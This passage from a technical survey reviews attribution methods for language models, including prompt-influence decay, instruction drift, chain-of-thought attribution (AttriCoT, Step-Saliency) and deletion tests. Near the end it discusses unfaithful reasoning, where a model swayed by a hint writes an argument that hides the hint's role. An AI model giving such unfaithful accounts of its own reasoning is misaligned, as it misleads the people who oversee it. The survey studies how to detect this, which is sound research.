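before the weights were scaled to sum to one. With 50 prompt tokens and otherwise uniform attention, boosting every prompt token this way would give the prompt 67 percent of the attention at t = 50 and 53 percent at t = 450, instead of 50 and 10 percent.

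As a control, Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage. The table shows α in the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m and the increase in perplexity. Half strength means the square root of the factor.

| Boost | Prompt: α | Prompt: perplexity | Control: α | Control: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Half strength | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
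| Full strength | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the decline much more than boosting the passage did, which supports dilution as a major cause. A separate correction for each attention head stopped the decline almost completely, but it raised perplexity by at least 140 percent. This result is weak evidence about how the unchanged model works, because the correction pushed the model so far from its normal operation. Even the milder boosts made predictions worse, which is expected when the model attends more to a prompt unrelated to the text.

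### Rescoring poems under another prompt

The internal vectors can change without changing the predictions. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured probabilities directly in *Production and Perception in LLMs*. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write 100 tokens on each of 1,089 topics, all animals or pairs of animals, from prompts such as "Please write a poem about a rabbit." They then fed the same poems back to the model, preceded by other prompts.

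| Prompt for rescoring | Mean absolute change in a token's probability |
|---|---|
| I would like you to write a poem about a rabbit | 0.010 |
| Here is a poem about a rabbit, please rate the poem | 0.034 |

Replacing a request to write the poem with a request to rate it changed the probabilities more than rewording the writing request did. The average change was 0.028 to 0.040 across 12 combinations of writing and rating prompts, compared with 0.010 to 0.024 between two writing prompts. Both kinds of prompt named the animal, so these changes reflect the task and wording, not the topic.

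The effect was largest at the start of the poem and then declined. Marklová and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the results for the rating prompt from token 10 to token 100:

change(x) = 0.0427 · e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

where x is the position in the poem. The curve falls from about 0.041 to 0.020 over this range.

These data can't settle whether the decline is exponential or follows a power law, as in Xiang's experiment. At token 1,000, the fitted exponential curve would be at 0.0016, while a power law with the same fall between tokens 10 and 100 would be at about 0.010. Even if the decline is exponential, its final level is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.0165. The estimated rate of decline also ranged from 0.009 to 0.057 across the 12 combinations.

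The choice of measure affects the result too. A fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 counts as only 0.0009, although the word has become ten times less likely. Log-probabilities would give such changes more weight.

Four other models showed the same early peak. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and EuroLLM-9B, as in Llama, the effect of the rating prompt moved closer to that of a reworded writing prompt as the poem went on. In gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two effects did not converge, and the rating prompt's was still clearly larger after 100 tokens. Instruction tuning alone doesn't explain this difference, because the Mistral model was also instruction-tuned. The prompt's direct influence can therefore fade without disappearing, at least over the length of a short poem.

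### Returns to the prompt

A smoothly declining average can hide steps where the model again depends heavily on the prompt. If each answer had one such step, but at a different point, the average over many answers would show no peak. Xiang's method would also miss most of these steps, because it averages over 16 neighbouring tokens and several unrelated passages.

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, avoided this problem by grouping output tokens by function. They gave four vision-language models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths problem. The models had to name the fruit first and then solve the problem, giving each answer in a set sentence such as "The fruit in the image is strawberry."

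For each output token, Gupta and colleagues separately added up the attention to the image, the maths problem, the instruction and the earlier output, and averaged each total over all layers and heads. They then subtracted each part's average over all steps, which removed the constant attention to the first token.

Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the name of the fruit, and attention to the maths problem peaked when it wrote the numerical answer. Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again when the model moved from one task to the other. Attention to the earlier output increased throughout. When the instruction reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks also reversed. A text-only model, Qwen2-7B, showed a similar pattern when it had to solve a maths problem and identify a sport from a description.

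Gupta and colleagues blocked attention at particular steps to check whether the peaks mattered. The table shows whether LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave any answer to the maths problem, correct or not, because only about 4 percent of its answers were correct even without blocking.

| Blocked attention | When | Fruit correct | Any maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.9% | 83.9% |
| To the image | during "The fruit in the image is" | 70.9% | – |
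| To the image | at the name of the fruit | 15.0% | – |
| To the instruction | at the change of task | 70.7% | 0.2% |
| To its own output | throughout | 16.3% | 2.7% |

The model needed the image to name the fruit but not to write the words leading up to it. It also needed the instruction again to begin the second task, although it had already written a full sentence. Without access to its own output, it often repeated itself, writing phrases such as "the fruit the fruit".

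These tests also cut off routes through other tokens. Accuracy fell to 33.4 percent when only the position that predicts the fruit was blocked from attending to the image, and to 15.0 percent when no token after the image could pass on information from it. The remaining correct answers were probably guesses, because the model often named common fruits such as bananas and apples.

High attention at one step can partly reflect the previous word. Attention to the image was high when the model predicted "strawberry" and stayed high at the next step, when that word became the input. The blocking tests are therefore stronger evidence than the attention peaks alone.

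Gupta and colleagues also boosted attention at selected steps, in a task where the model had to describe a contradiction between an image and its caption. The table shows how often the model described both correctly.

| Model | No boost | Image boosted at every step | Image or caption boosted when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3% | 8.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
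| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% |

In this task, increasing attention to the image helped only at certain steps, and increasing it at every step made the caption much worse.

Such returns can occur during an overall decline. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that, in every model and benchmark it tested, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of output tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the earlier output grew. These averages can't show whether a particular word late in the answer depends on the image.

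### Which words depend on the image

EAGLE, a method by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, estimates this for each word. It keeps the output fixed and works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions, typically 64.
2. Look for the region that most raises the probability of the chosen words when it is visible and most lowers it when it is missing. Add it to an empty image.
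3. Repeat this until all regions are in order.
4. Add the regions in that order and record each word's probability after every addition.

Write pᵣ for the probability of a word when r regions are visible. Its influence score is

I = Σᵣ (pᵣ − minⱼ pⱼ)

where the minimum is the word's lowest probability at any point in the sequence. A word that stays equally probable throughout scores zero, which suggests that the model could predict it from the text alone. The next table gives two invented examples with four regions.

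| Word | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues use the whole sequence because comparing a word's probability only with and without the image can mislead. The probability may rise when some regions appear and fall when others do, so it could be similar at both ends of the sequence even if the image had a large effect.

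The formula would give a score of zero to a word that depended on the image if the first region alone raised the word to its final probability, because all the values would then be equal. The algorithm in the supplement to *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* uses a different formula, which subtracts each probability from the highest one. This can reverse the ranking of two words. A word with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 2.4 with the main formula and 0.8 with the other, while a word with 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.8 with the main formula and 2.4 with the other. Anyone comparing scores between words needs to know which formula the software uses.

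In deletion and insertion tests, EAGLE was better at finding important regions than two gradient-based methods. On image captions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its insertion score was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for both of the others (higher is better). Its deletion score was 0.46, compared with 0.51 for the better of the two (lower is better). These tests assess the order of the regions, not the influence scores of the words. The method is also slow: ordering 64 regions takes about 2,080 runs, and explaining one caption took around seven minutes.

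The captions had at most 20 words, so these experiments can't show how often a model returns to an image in a long answer. The scores also leave out indirect influence, because the output stays fixed.

### What survives when the model writes freely

Xiang also let models write their own continuations, which tests the regeneration effect. For three hand-written scenes, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m wrote 32 texts after each version of the prompt. A simple classifier then predicted from a short stretch of each text which of two prompts preceded it.

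After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect changed details, paraphrases or changes of genre. It could still identify the language of the prompt, with 81 percent accuracy for Qwen and 84 percent for Pythia, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The classifier only counted words in a stretch of 8 or 32 tokens, so it may have missed subtler traces of the other changes.

The output probably stayed in the prompt's language because the prompt determines the language of the first words, and those words determine the language of the next ones. A stronger direct influence from the prompt does not explain it. In trained Pythia-160m, prompts in different languages followed by the same English passage had an α between 0.54 and 0.65 in the layers after the second, close to the values for a change of one word.

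The first word can carry the prompt's influence through a long text. Suppose the prompt directly affects only that word, and each later word has a 99.99 percent chance of being in the same language as the one before. The rescoring effect is then zero from the second word on, yet a text that begins in French has a 98 percent chance of staying in French for 200 words.

Real texts are less stable. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 texts switched language, mostly to Chinese. Even a small direct influence from the prompt can therefore matter over a long output if it prevents such switches.

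An experiment with instruction-tuned models suggests that small changes in the prompt's influence on each token can add up over a long output. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct received the system prompt "answer only in French" and wrote outputs of 2,048 tokens. Without a boost to the prompt, 31 percent of the outputs were entirely in French, compared with 94 percent with a half-strength boost. If all outputs began in French and the risk of switching languages were constant, that risk would have been about 1 in 1,750 per token without the boost and 1 in 33,000 with it. Most rescoring tests would not detect this difference of about 0.0005 in probability at a single step.

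The theorem allows this kind of accumulation. It limits the prompt's effect at each step, but the sum of these limits grows without bound as the output gets longer.

More attention to the instruction also had an unwanted effect in the same kind of test with the larger 1.5B model, where the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. This happened partly because the models had to keep writing after their stories had ended. A constant boost of the same average strength worked about as well as one that grew with the output. A language instruction applies to every word, which may be why constant attention helped here but not in the image task.

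### Instruction drift in conversations

In a long conversation, a model may gradually stop following an instruction from the beginning. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having pairs of chatbots with different instructions talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, and the paper suggests that falling attention to the instruction contributed to the drift.

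Newer models also drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that compliance falls in several model architectures as the conversation gets longer. In Xiang's test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a user kept asking in English for the next chapter of a story that the model was supposed to write in French. The share of French was 0.90 in the first reply and 0.81 to 0.87 in later ones. Boosting attention to the instruction raised the share in the last three replies to between 0.90 and 0.96, but with only 32 conversations per setting, the improvement could be due to chance.

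Conversations also differ from a single long output because the user keeps adding text. If the original instruction was to answer in another language, each English message makes that instruction a smaller share of the context and can also lead the model to switch to English.

A model may also drift because it doesn't apply instructions that it can still retrieve from its context. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) asks models to restate the original constraints during a conversation and then checks whether their final proposal follows them. It counts cases where a model restates at least 80 percent of the constraints correctly and still breaks them.

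Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents kept to a goal in a simulation with a budget and stocks. GPT-5-Mini struggled to do so when the system prompt didn't say that it had to use the entire budget, including the stocks it already held, but followed the goal consistently when this was stated. Dilution can't easily explain the difference, since the rest of the system prompt was identical.

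Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) measures drift as the KL divergence between a model's predictions and those of a reference model that keeps to the goal. The paper predicts that, under mild assumptions about memory and randomness, this divergence settles at a stable level.

Training on multi-turn conversations can also reduce drift. *DIAL* (2026) describes a trained add-on that controls how strongly a model follows an instruction. The add-on's effect weakened over a ten-turn conversation, and its score had fallen to 0.75 by the last turn. But when half of its training examples began with one to four unrelated turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

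## Reasoning text between the prompt and the answer

Many current models write a long reasoning text before they answer. A marker token usually separates the reasoning from the answer. The answer can depend on the prompt, the reasoning or both.

Suppose a user asks, "A pen costs 3 dollars. How much do 4 pens cost?" The model first writes "Each pen costs 3 dollars, and there are 4 pens. 4 · 3 = 12." and then answers "12 dollars." To produce the final "12", it could copy the number from the reasoning or multiply 4 by 3 again. The table lists the questions we can use attribution to investigate for each part.

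| Scores of | For the reasoning | For the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which parts of the question led to this step? | Did the answer use the question directly? |
| Reasoning | Which earlier steps does this step build on? | Which steps did the answer draw on? |
| Answer | – | How far does the answer continue its own wording? |

The scores for the answer may highlight only the line "4 · 3 = 12" in the reasoning. To find out where that line came from, a user also needs the scores for the reasoning. Tracing methods such as CAGE combine the two sets of scores.

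### AttriCoT: scoring every step

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a method called AttriCoT that fills in both columns. It needs only the model's output probabilities and works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into sentences or lines, and split the reasoning and the answer at blank lines. The pieces are called units.
2. Remove one unit and run the model once on the remaining text. For every later output unit, record the mean log-probability of its tokens.
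3. Repeat this for each unit.
4. For each output unit, fit a linear equation that predicts its log-probability from the earlier units that were present.

With prompt units x₁, …, x_S and output units y₁, …, y_T, the equation for unit yₜ is

mean log p(yₜ) = γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ · [xₛ present] + Σᵢ βᵢₜ · [yᵢ present] + uₜ

where i runs over the output units before yₜ. A bracket is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients α and β are the attribution scores, and uₜ is whatever the linear equation fails to capture. Together, the equations form a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on its causes. Here the possible causes of a unit are all the units before it.

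The table shows invented mean log-probabilities for the pen example.

| Removed unit | "4 · 3 = 12." | "12 dollars." |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| A pen costs 3 dollars. | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| How much do 4 pens cost? | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Each pen costs 3 dollars, and there are 4 pens. | −0.90 | −0.06 |
| 4 · 3 = 12. | – | −0.45 |

The first line of reasoning scores 0.80 for the calculation but only 0.01 for the answer. One run without that line gives both scores, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. For 5 prompt units and 40 output units, AttriCoT gets 980 scores from 45 such runs, plus one run on the original text.

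In this default version, the scores are the same as occlusion scores. Each equation has as many unknowns as there are different measurements, so it fits them perfectly. Each coefficient is therefore the drop in log-probability when that unit is missing. The structural causal model adds something to occlusion only when several units are missing at once, as in the AttriCoT-2x variant, which also removes random pairs. Both versions keep the rest of the text fixed, so they measure direct influence.

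Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH500), PhD-level science (GPQA-Diamond), questions from 14 fields (MMLU-Pro) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Three of the four models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning texts. The fourth was Qwen3-8B.

For each output unit, they removed up to 20 percent of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the output unit's log-probability fell. The table shows the area under the curve of this drop against the share of units removed, on GSM8K, where higher is better. Thought Anchors is an earlier method that also removes one sentence at a time, but it measures the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the removal. For the last column, a language model ranked the units itself.

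| Model | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors | Best prompted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT did better than Thought Anchors in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, where the two were almost equal. The test favours AttriCoT because it measures the same log-probabilities that AttriCoT uses for its scores. AttriCoT-2x, which doubles the number of runs, helped very little. For R1-Llama-8B on GSM8K, it raised the area from 231.0 to 232.4.

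### Differences between models and domains

On GSM8K, the mean absolute score per pair of units was 0.226 for R1-Qwen-14B and 0.047 for R1-Qwen3-8B. But scores were generally lower in longer texts, and R1-Qwen-14B wrote the shortest reasoning while R1-Qwen3-8B wrote the longest. The gap may reflect length more than a difference in how the models reason.

A reasoning step's influence usually fell quickly over the next few steps and then levelled off, but it fell much more slowly for Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles. In R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-14B, the last steps had less influence than the middle steps on what followed in GSM8K problems, but more in MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic problems.

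To see when models return to the question, Wei and colleagues divided the mean absolute score of the prompt units by the mean over all earlier units. This ratio started high, fell during the first 20 to 40 percent of the output, and peaked again between 50 and 80 percent. The second peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model first works on its own reasoning and then goes back to the question to check its answer, but they have not tested this explanation.

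Part of the second rise could come from the formula. Suppose five prompt units always score 0.1 each, the five most recent output units score 0.5 each, and all other output units score zero. The ratio is 0.5 with 10 earlier output units and 3.3 with 95, because the added zeros lower the overall mean. The prompt has 17 percent of the total score in both cases. Wei and colleagues also computed the prompt's share of the total, which added zeros don't affect, and found a similar but less clear pattern.

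### How answer tokens read the reasoning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, measured attention from answer tokens in three distilled R1 models, using 100 MATH-500 problems per model. Averaged over all layers and heads, answer tokens attended most to the answer itself, substantially to the reasoning, and relatively little to the question. Some heads in early layers favoured the reasoning simply because it was long, but the attention of certain heads in the middle layers moved through the reasoning in order as the model wrote the answer.

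Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, investigated whether this movement goes together with correct answers. For each answer token i, they computed the average position of its attention in the reasoning:

centroidᵢ = Σⱼ tⱼ · pᵢⱼ

where tⱼ is the position of reasoning token j on a scale from 0 to 1, and pᵢⱼ is its share of the attention that answer token i pays to the reasoning. In correct solutions, the centroid usually moved forward as the answer progressed, while attention kept returning to important points such as the conditions of the problem and the conclusion. A centroid can hide such returns. If a token pays 80 percent of its attention to position 0.25 and the rest to position 0.75, the centroid is 0.35, where the token pays no attention at all. Chen and colleagues therefore also used full attention maps.

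Three people judged whether solutions by R1-Llama-8B to GSM8K problems showed this focused, forward-moving pattern.

| Sample | Answer | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | correct | 159 | 12 |
| | incorrect | 3 | 23 |
| 50 correct and 50 incorrect | correct | 48 | 2 |
| | incorrect | 4 | 46 |

The annotators disagreed on the remaining 3 random solutions. The association is strong, but it doesn't show that orderly reading causes correct answers. Confused reasoning could lead to both scattered attention and a wrong answer. An answer that restates a clear solution step by step would also tend to follow the reasoning in order.

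Chen and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing the model's internal vectors while it wrote. To these vectors they added the average difference between the vectors from correct solutions with orderly reading and those from incorrect solutions without it. For R1-Llama-8B on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 85.8 to 88.4 percent, the largest gain on that dataset. The same technique reached 87.5 percent without selecting solutions by reading pattern, so the selection added only 0.9 points. The intervention also changed the vectors during the reasoning part, so the gain may come from better reasoning rather than better reading of it.

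Zhang and colleagues tested the link from reasoning to answer more directly. They used pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They ran the model on both questions, then copied its internal vector for the result stated in the reasoning from one run into the other. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch to the other run's preference, replacing this token's vector in a single layer had an effect of up to about 0.5. In the middle layers, the effect of the reasoning token faded and the tokens just before the answer became important. This suggests that information moves from the reasoning to the answer in those layers.

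This intervention shows that the answer can depend on a result stated in the reasoning. It doesn't show that the steps before that result were necessary, because the copied vector belonged to the result itself.

### Where reasoning goes wrong

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, look for differences between correct and incorrect reasoning with a method called Step-Saliency. For each predicted token t and earlier token k, it computes

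Iₜₖ = average over heads of |aₜₖ · ∂Lₜ/∂aₜₖ|

where aₜₖ is the attention weight and Lₜ is the negative log-probability of token t. It scales the scores for each predicted token to sum to one, then averages them over every pair of reasoning steps. The result is a map for each layer that shows how strongly each step depends on earlier ones.

Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and found two patterns. In the lower layers, incorrect solutions depended mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and little on the question or early steps, which they call "shallow lock-in". In the upper layers, the influence of the reasoning faded faster in incorrect solutions, and the final answer depended mainly on itself and the last few steps, which they call "deep decay". Both patterns appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B.

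The averages depend on step length. If half of each token's score stays within its own step, the average is 0.025 for a step of 20 tokens and 0.05 for a step of 10. Incorrect solutions with shorter steps would appear more locked in, even if their tokens spread their scores in the same way.

Xu and colleagues then tried to correct both patterns while the model was writing. Their method, StepFlow, guarantees earlier text a minimum share of attention in the lowest quarter of the layers. In the highest quarter, it adds a small part of the previous step's average value vector at the start of each new step. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose by 4.6 to 11.8 percentage points across six model set-ups. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort, accuracy was 62.0 percent without StepFlow, 64.5 percent with only the lower-layer change, 64.0 percent with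 only the upper-layer change, and 69.2 percent with both.

Applying the changes to more layers reduced the gain. In most of the corrected errors, the model had failed to carry forward a premise or an intermediate result; few involved a misunderstood concept. This fits the diagnosis, but better access to earlier text could help even if the patterns in the maps weren't what caused the errors. Xu and colleagues call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved".

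### Choosing which reasoning to train on

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, use attribution to choose training text. They divide reasoning into segments at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and compute each token's Integrated Gradients score for the correct answer. For a segment with N tokens, they define

strength = Σ |IG| / √N

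consistency = |Σ IG| / Σ |IG|

For example, four tokens with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 have a strength of 0.5 and a consistency of 0.8. A consistency of 1 means that all the scores have the same sign. Wang and colleagues take very high consistency to indicate superficial text, such as an unnecessary explanation of a result, and moderate consistency to indicate that the model is weighing possibilities.

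In reasoning by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 30 to 40 percent of the segments held 80 percent of the total strength, whether or not the answer was correct. The formula contributes to this concentration because it favours long segments. If all tokens have the same score, a segment of 100 tokens has twice the strength of a segment of 25.

Wang and colleagues trained models on full reasoning texts but counted prediction errors only in segments with high strength and a consistency of at most 0.8. The table shows average results on six benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model that always output the most probable token.

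| Training | Accuracy | Output length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 20,244 |
| Full reasoning text | 44.8% | 16,520 |
| Random segments | 45.1% | 15,138 |
| High-strength segments | 46.9% | 14,715 |
| High strength and moderate consistency | 46.9% | 13,506 |
| Other segments deleted from the text | 43.9% | 15,097 |

Choosing segments by strength improved accuracy, while choosing them by consistency only shortened the output. When the model sampled its tokens, the advantage over training on the full text shrank from 2.1 to 0.8 points. The experiment shows that the scores are useful for selecting training text, but not that the original model used those segments to reach its answer.

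Wang and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients because occlusion underrates early segments when the text that builds on them stays in place. But Integrated Gradients also keeps that text fixed, so neither method measures how an early segment led the model to write the later ones.

### The lasting effect of the first token

A word can also affect the reasoning without adding facts. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that three distilled R1 models wrote much longer reasoning when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers chose the first token, so the token itself has an effect.

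The first token could have its effect entirely through the words that immediately follow it. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced only that token, kept the next 199, and let the model continue. The table shows how many more reasoning tokens the model wrote on average for GSM8K problems.

| Model | Long opening kept | Changed to "First" | Short opening kept | Changed to "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
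| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 666 | 47 | 235 |

The first token must therefore directly influence the text beyond the first 200 tokens, although part of its total effect on length is indirect. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 3.1 points after the change to "First", so the reasoning was not shorter simply because the edit had confused the model. The effect was weaker in programming tasks, where changing a long opening to a short one reduced the remaining length by 5 to 13 percent.

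Liu and colleagues then compared the model's predictions after "First" and "Okay" while keeping all later words the same. The 10 percent of positions where the predictions differed most accounted for about 69 to 82 percent of the total Jensen–Shannon divergence. In one example, the differences came in separate peaks, which were larger and more frequent early in the reasoning than later.

Two interventions show that the peaks matter:

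- Blocking attention to the first token at these positions reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51 to 96 percent. Blocking it at every third position had a smaller effect, even though this affected more positions.
- Sampling the next token at these positions as if the text had begun with the other word made "First" texts 3.7 to 7.9 times as long and "Okay" texts 53 to 90 percent shorter.

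The first token "Okay" can more than double the length of the reasoning, but its attribution score would be low if averaged over all steps. Such scores measure a token's effect on the probability of particular words, while length depends on many choices over the whole text. All three models learned from R1's reasoning texts, so other models may not be as sensitive to their first token.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

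Reasoning improves answers on average. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a short statement that the model had finished thinking, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 10 points in the distilled models and about 5 points in the full R1 model. But a particular answer may not depend on every reasoning step before it.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by changing one step in a correct solution, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. It counted the error as propagated if the final answer was wrong. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT.

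| Dataset | Accuracy before the change | Errors that propagated |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, the model usually ignored the false step and still reached the correct answer. The answer depended more on the written reasoning in tasks that the model found harder. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to difficulty and very little to the type of change. But the type of change did matter within the multistep arithmetic task of BIG-Bench Hard, where misleading sentences led to at most 24.2 percent wrong answers and altered numbers and operations led to 64.5 percent.

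After a false step, the model could still use the correct steps before it, and it could write new ones afterwards. A correct answer therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored all its reasoning.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model reading a completed reasoning text relies mainly on an explicit statement of the answer, such as a final line that reads "the answer is 12", and less on the steps before it. If so, most of the answer's attribution score would fall on that line, even if the model needed the earlier steps to write it.

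A high score on the reasoning text, if removing the text confirms it, shows that the model read the answer from there, but not that the text records everything the model computed. The model may have computed the answer before writing a justification, then copied it from that justification. Its internal vectors may also contain calculations that never appear as words. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that in controlled tests of Qwen3-8B, internal states mattered more than the written text on ordinary tasks, but less on another group of tasks.

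Suppose a prompt contains the remark "A professor thinks the answer is B", and the model writes a plausible argument for B without mentioning the professor. If tokens are scored for their influence on the answer, the argument could get the entire score, even if the remark determined the choice. Scoring tokens for their influence on the first reasoning step that favours B might reveal the remark's effect. A stronger test is to delete the remark and have the model write both the reasoning and the answer again several times.

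## Testing attributions over both phases

To test whether one part of a prompt, such as the professor's remark, affected the answer, researchers can delete it and have the model answer again. To test a whole ranking of tokens, they usually remove the tokens in order of their scores and track how the prediction changes.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test blanks out tokens from highest-scoring to lowest until every token is blank. Its result is the average of the measurements, or the area under the curve, which is small if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts with every token blank and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

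The table shows both tests for "noir" with invented probabilities and only three prompt words. "Le chien est" stays in place throughout.

| Order of words | Deletion | Mean | Insertion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, French, dog | 0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.66 |
| dog, French, black | 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.90 | 0.24 |

The two tests can give different results when a prompt contains redundant tokens. If the colour appears twice in the prompt, deleting one mention changes little, but restoring either one to a blank prompt makes "noir" probable again.

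For a whole output, Yuan and colleagues take the mean log-probability of its tokens and convert it back to a probability f. They then rescale the deletion curve so that it runs from 1 to 0:

rₖ = minⱼ≤ₖ (fⱼ − f_K) / (f₀ − f_K)

Here fⱼ is the value after j deletions and K is the total number of deletions. Rescaling makes outputs with different starting probabilities comparable. The minimum prevents the curve from rising again, which hides some information. Yuan and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so a token that made the output less probable can be deleted early. This raises the probability, but the curve stays flat.

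### Matching the test to the scores

Nguyen's rule for all such tests is to change only the eligible tokens, hold everything else fixed, and measure the same quantity the scores explain.

Suppose a map scores only the prompt words for their effect on "noir". A test that also blanks out "est" would sharply lower the probability of "noir", but the drop wouldn't show whether the map ranked the prompt words correctly. A map for the whole sentence may correctly rank "French" first, but it would look bad if the test measured only the probability of "noir".

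Following the rule has the drawback of favouring methods that already use the test's own measurement, as with AttriCoT and DeltaTrace. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four methods in this way. With Qwen3-8B, removing the single highest-scoring passage had the largest effect on all three main datasets when the scores came from AttriBoT, a fast approximation of occlusion. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals, was best at predicting the effects of random removals.

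Trinh and colleagues therefore also counted correct answers, both after removing the highest-scoring passages and after keeping only those passages. On this combined measure, a third method, TracLLM, did best in seven of nine comparisons.

### Rescoring and regeneration

Long outputs often repeat facts. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and a model writes a 100-token summary that mentions the year twice. The table shows invented probabilities for the two mentions, with the summary held fixed.

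| Blanked out | First "1932" | Second "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| the year in the report | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| the year in the report and the first mention in the summary | – | 0.02 |

The year in the report has an occlusion score of about 4.6 for the first mention and 0.01 for the second. A deletion test on the second mention would therefore penalise a map that ranks the report's year first, even though the year originally came from the report. That result is right as a measure of direct influence, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know the source.

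A test of the whole summary includes the first mention, but averaging over tokens can hide the effect there. If nothing else changes, the mean log-probability falls by 0.046 per token, and the rescaled probability f falls by less than 5 percent.

Regenerating the summary avoids the problem of the repeated fact. Without the year in the report, the model might write "The bridge opened in the early twentieth century and still carries trains." The new summary no longer contains the year, so the deletion mattered. But it has no second "1932" whose probability we can compare with the original's, and its other words have changed too.

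*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) argues for comparing scores on a common response history because different opening words would mix indirect and direct influence.

A regeneration test therefore needs a measure that works even when the texts differ. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a separate language model to check whether the newly generated text still implies the original sentence. This check accepts paraphrases and still works if the information moves to another sentence.

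The model may also reproduce a deleted fact from memory. Suppose "1932" appears in 19 of 20 summaries when the model reads the full report, and in 17 of 20 when the year is deleted. The difference could be small because the model learned about the bridge in training, and it might still rely on the report for a year it had not learned.

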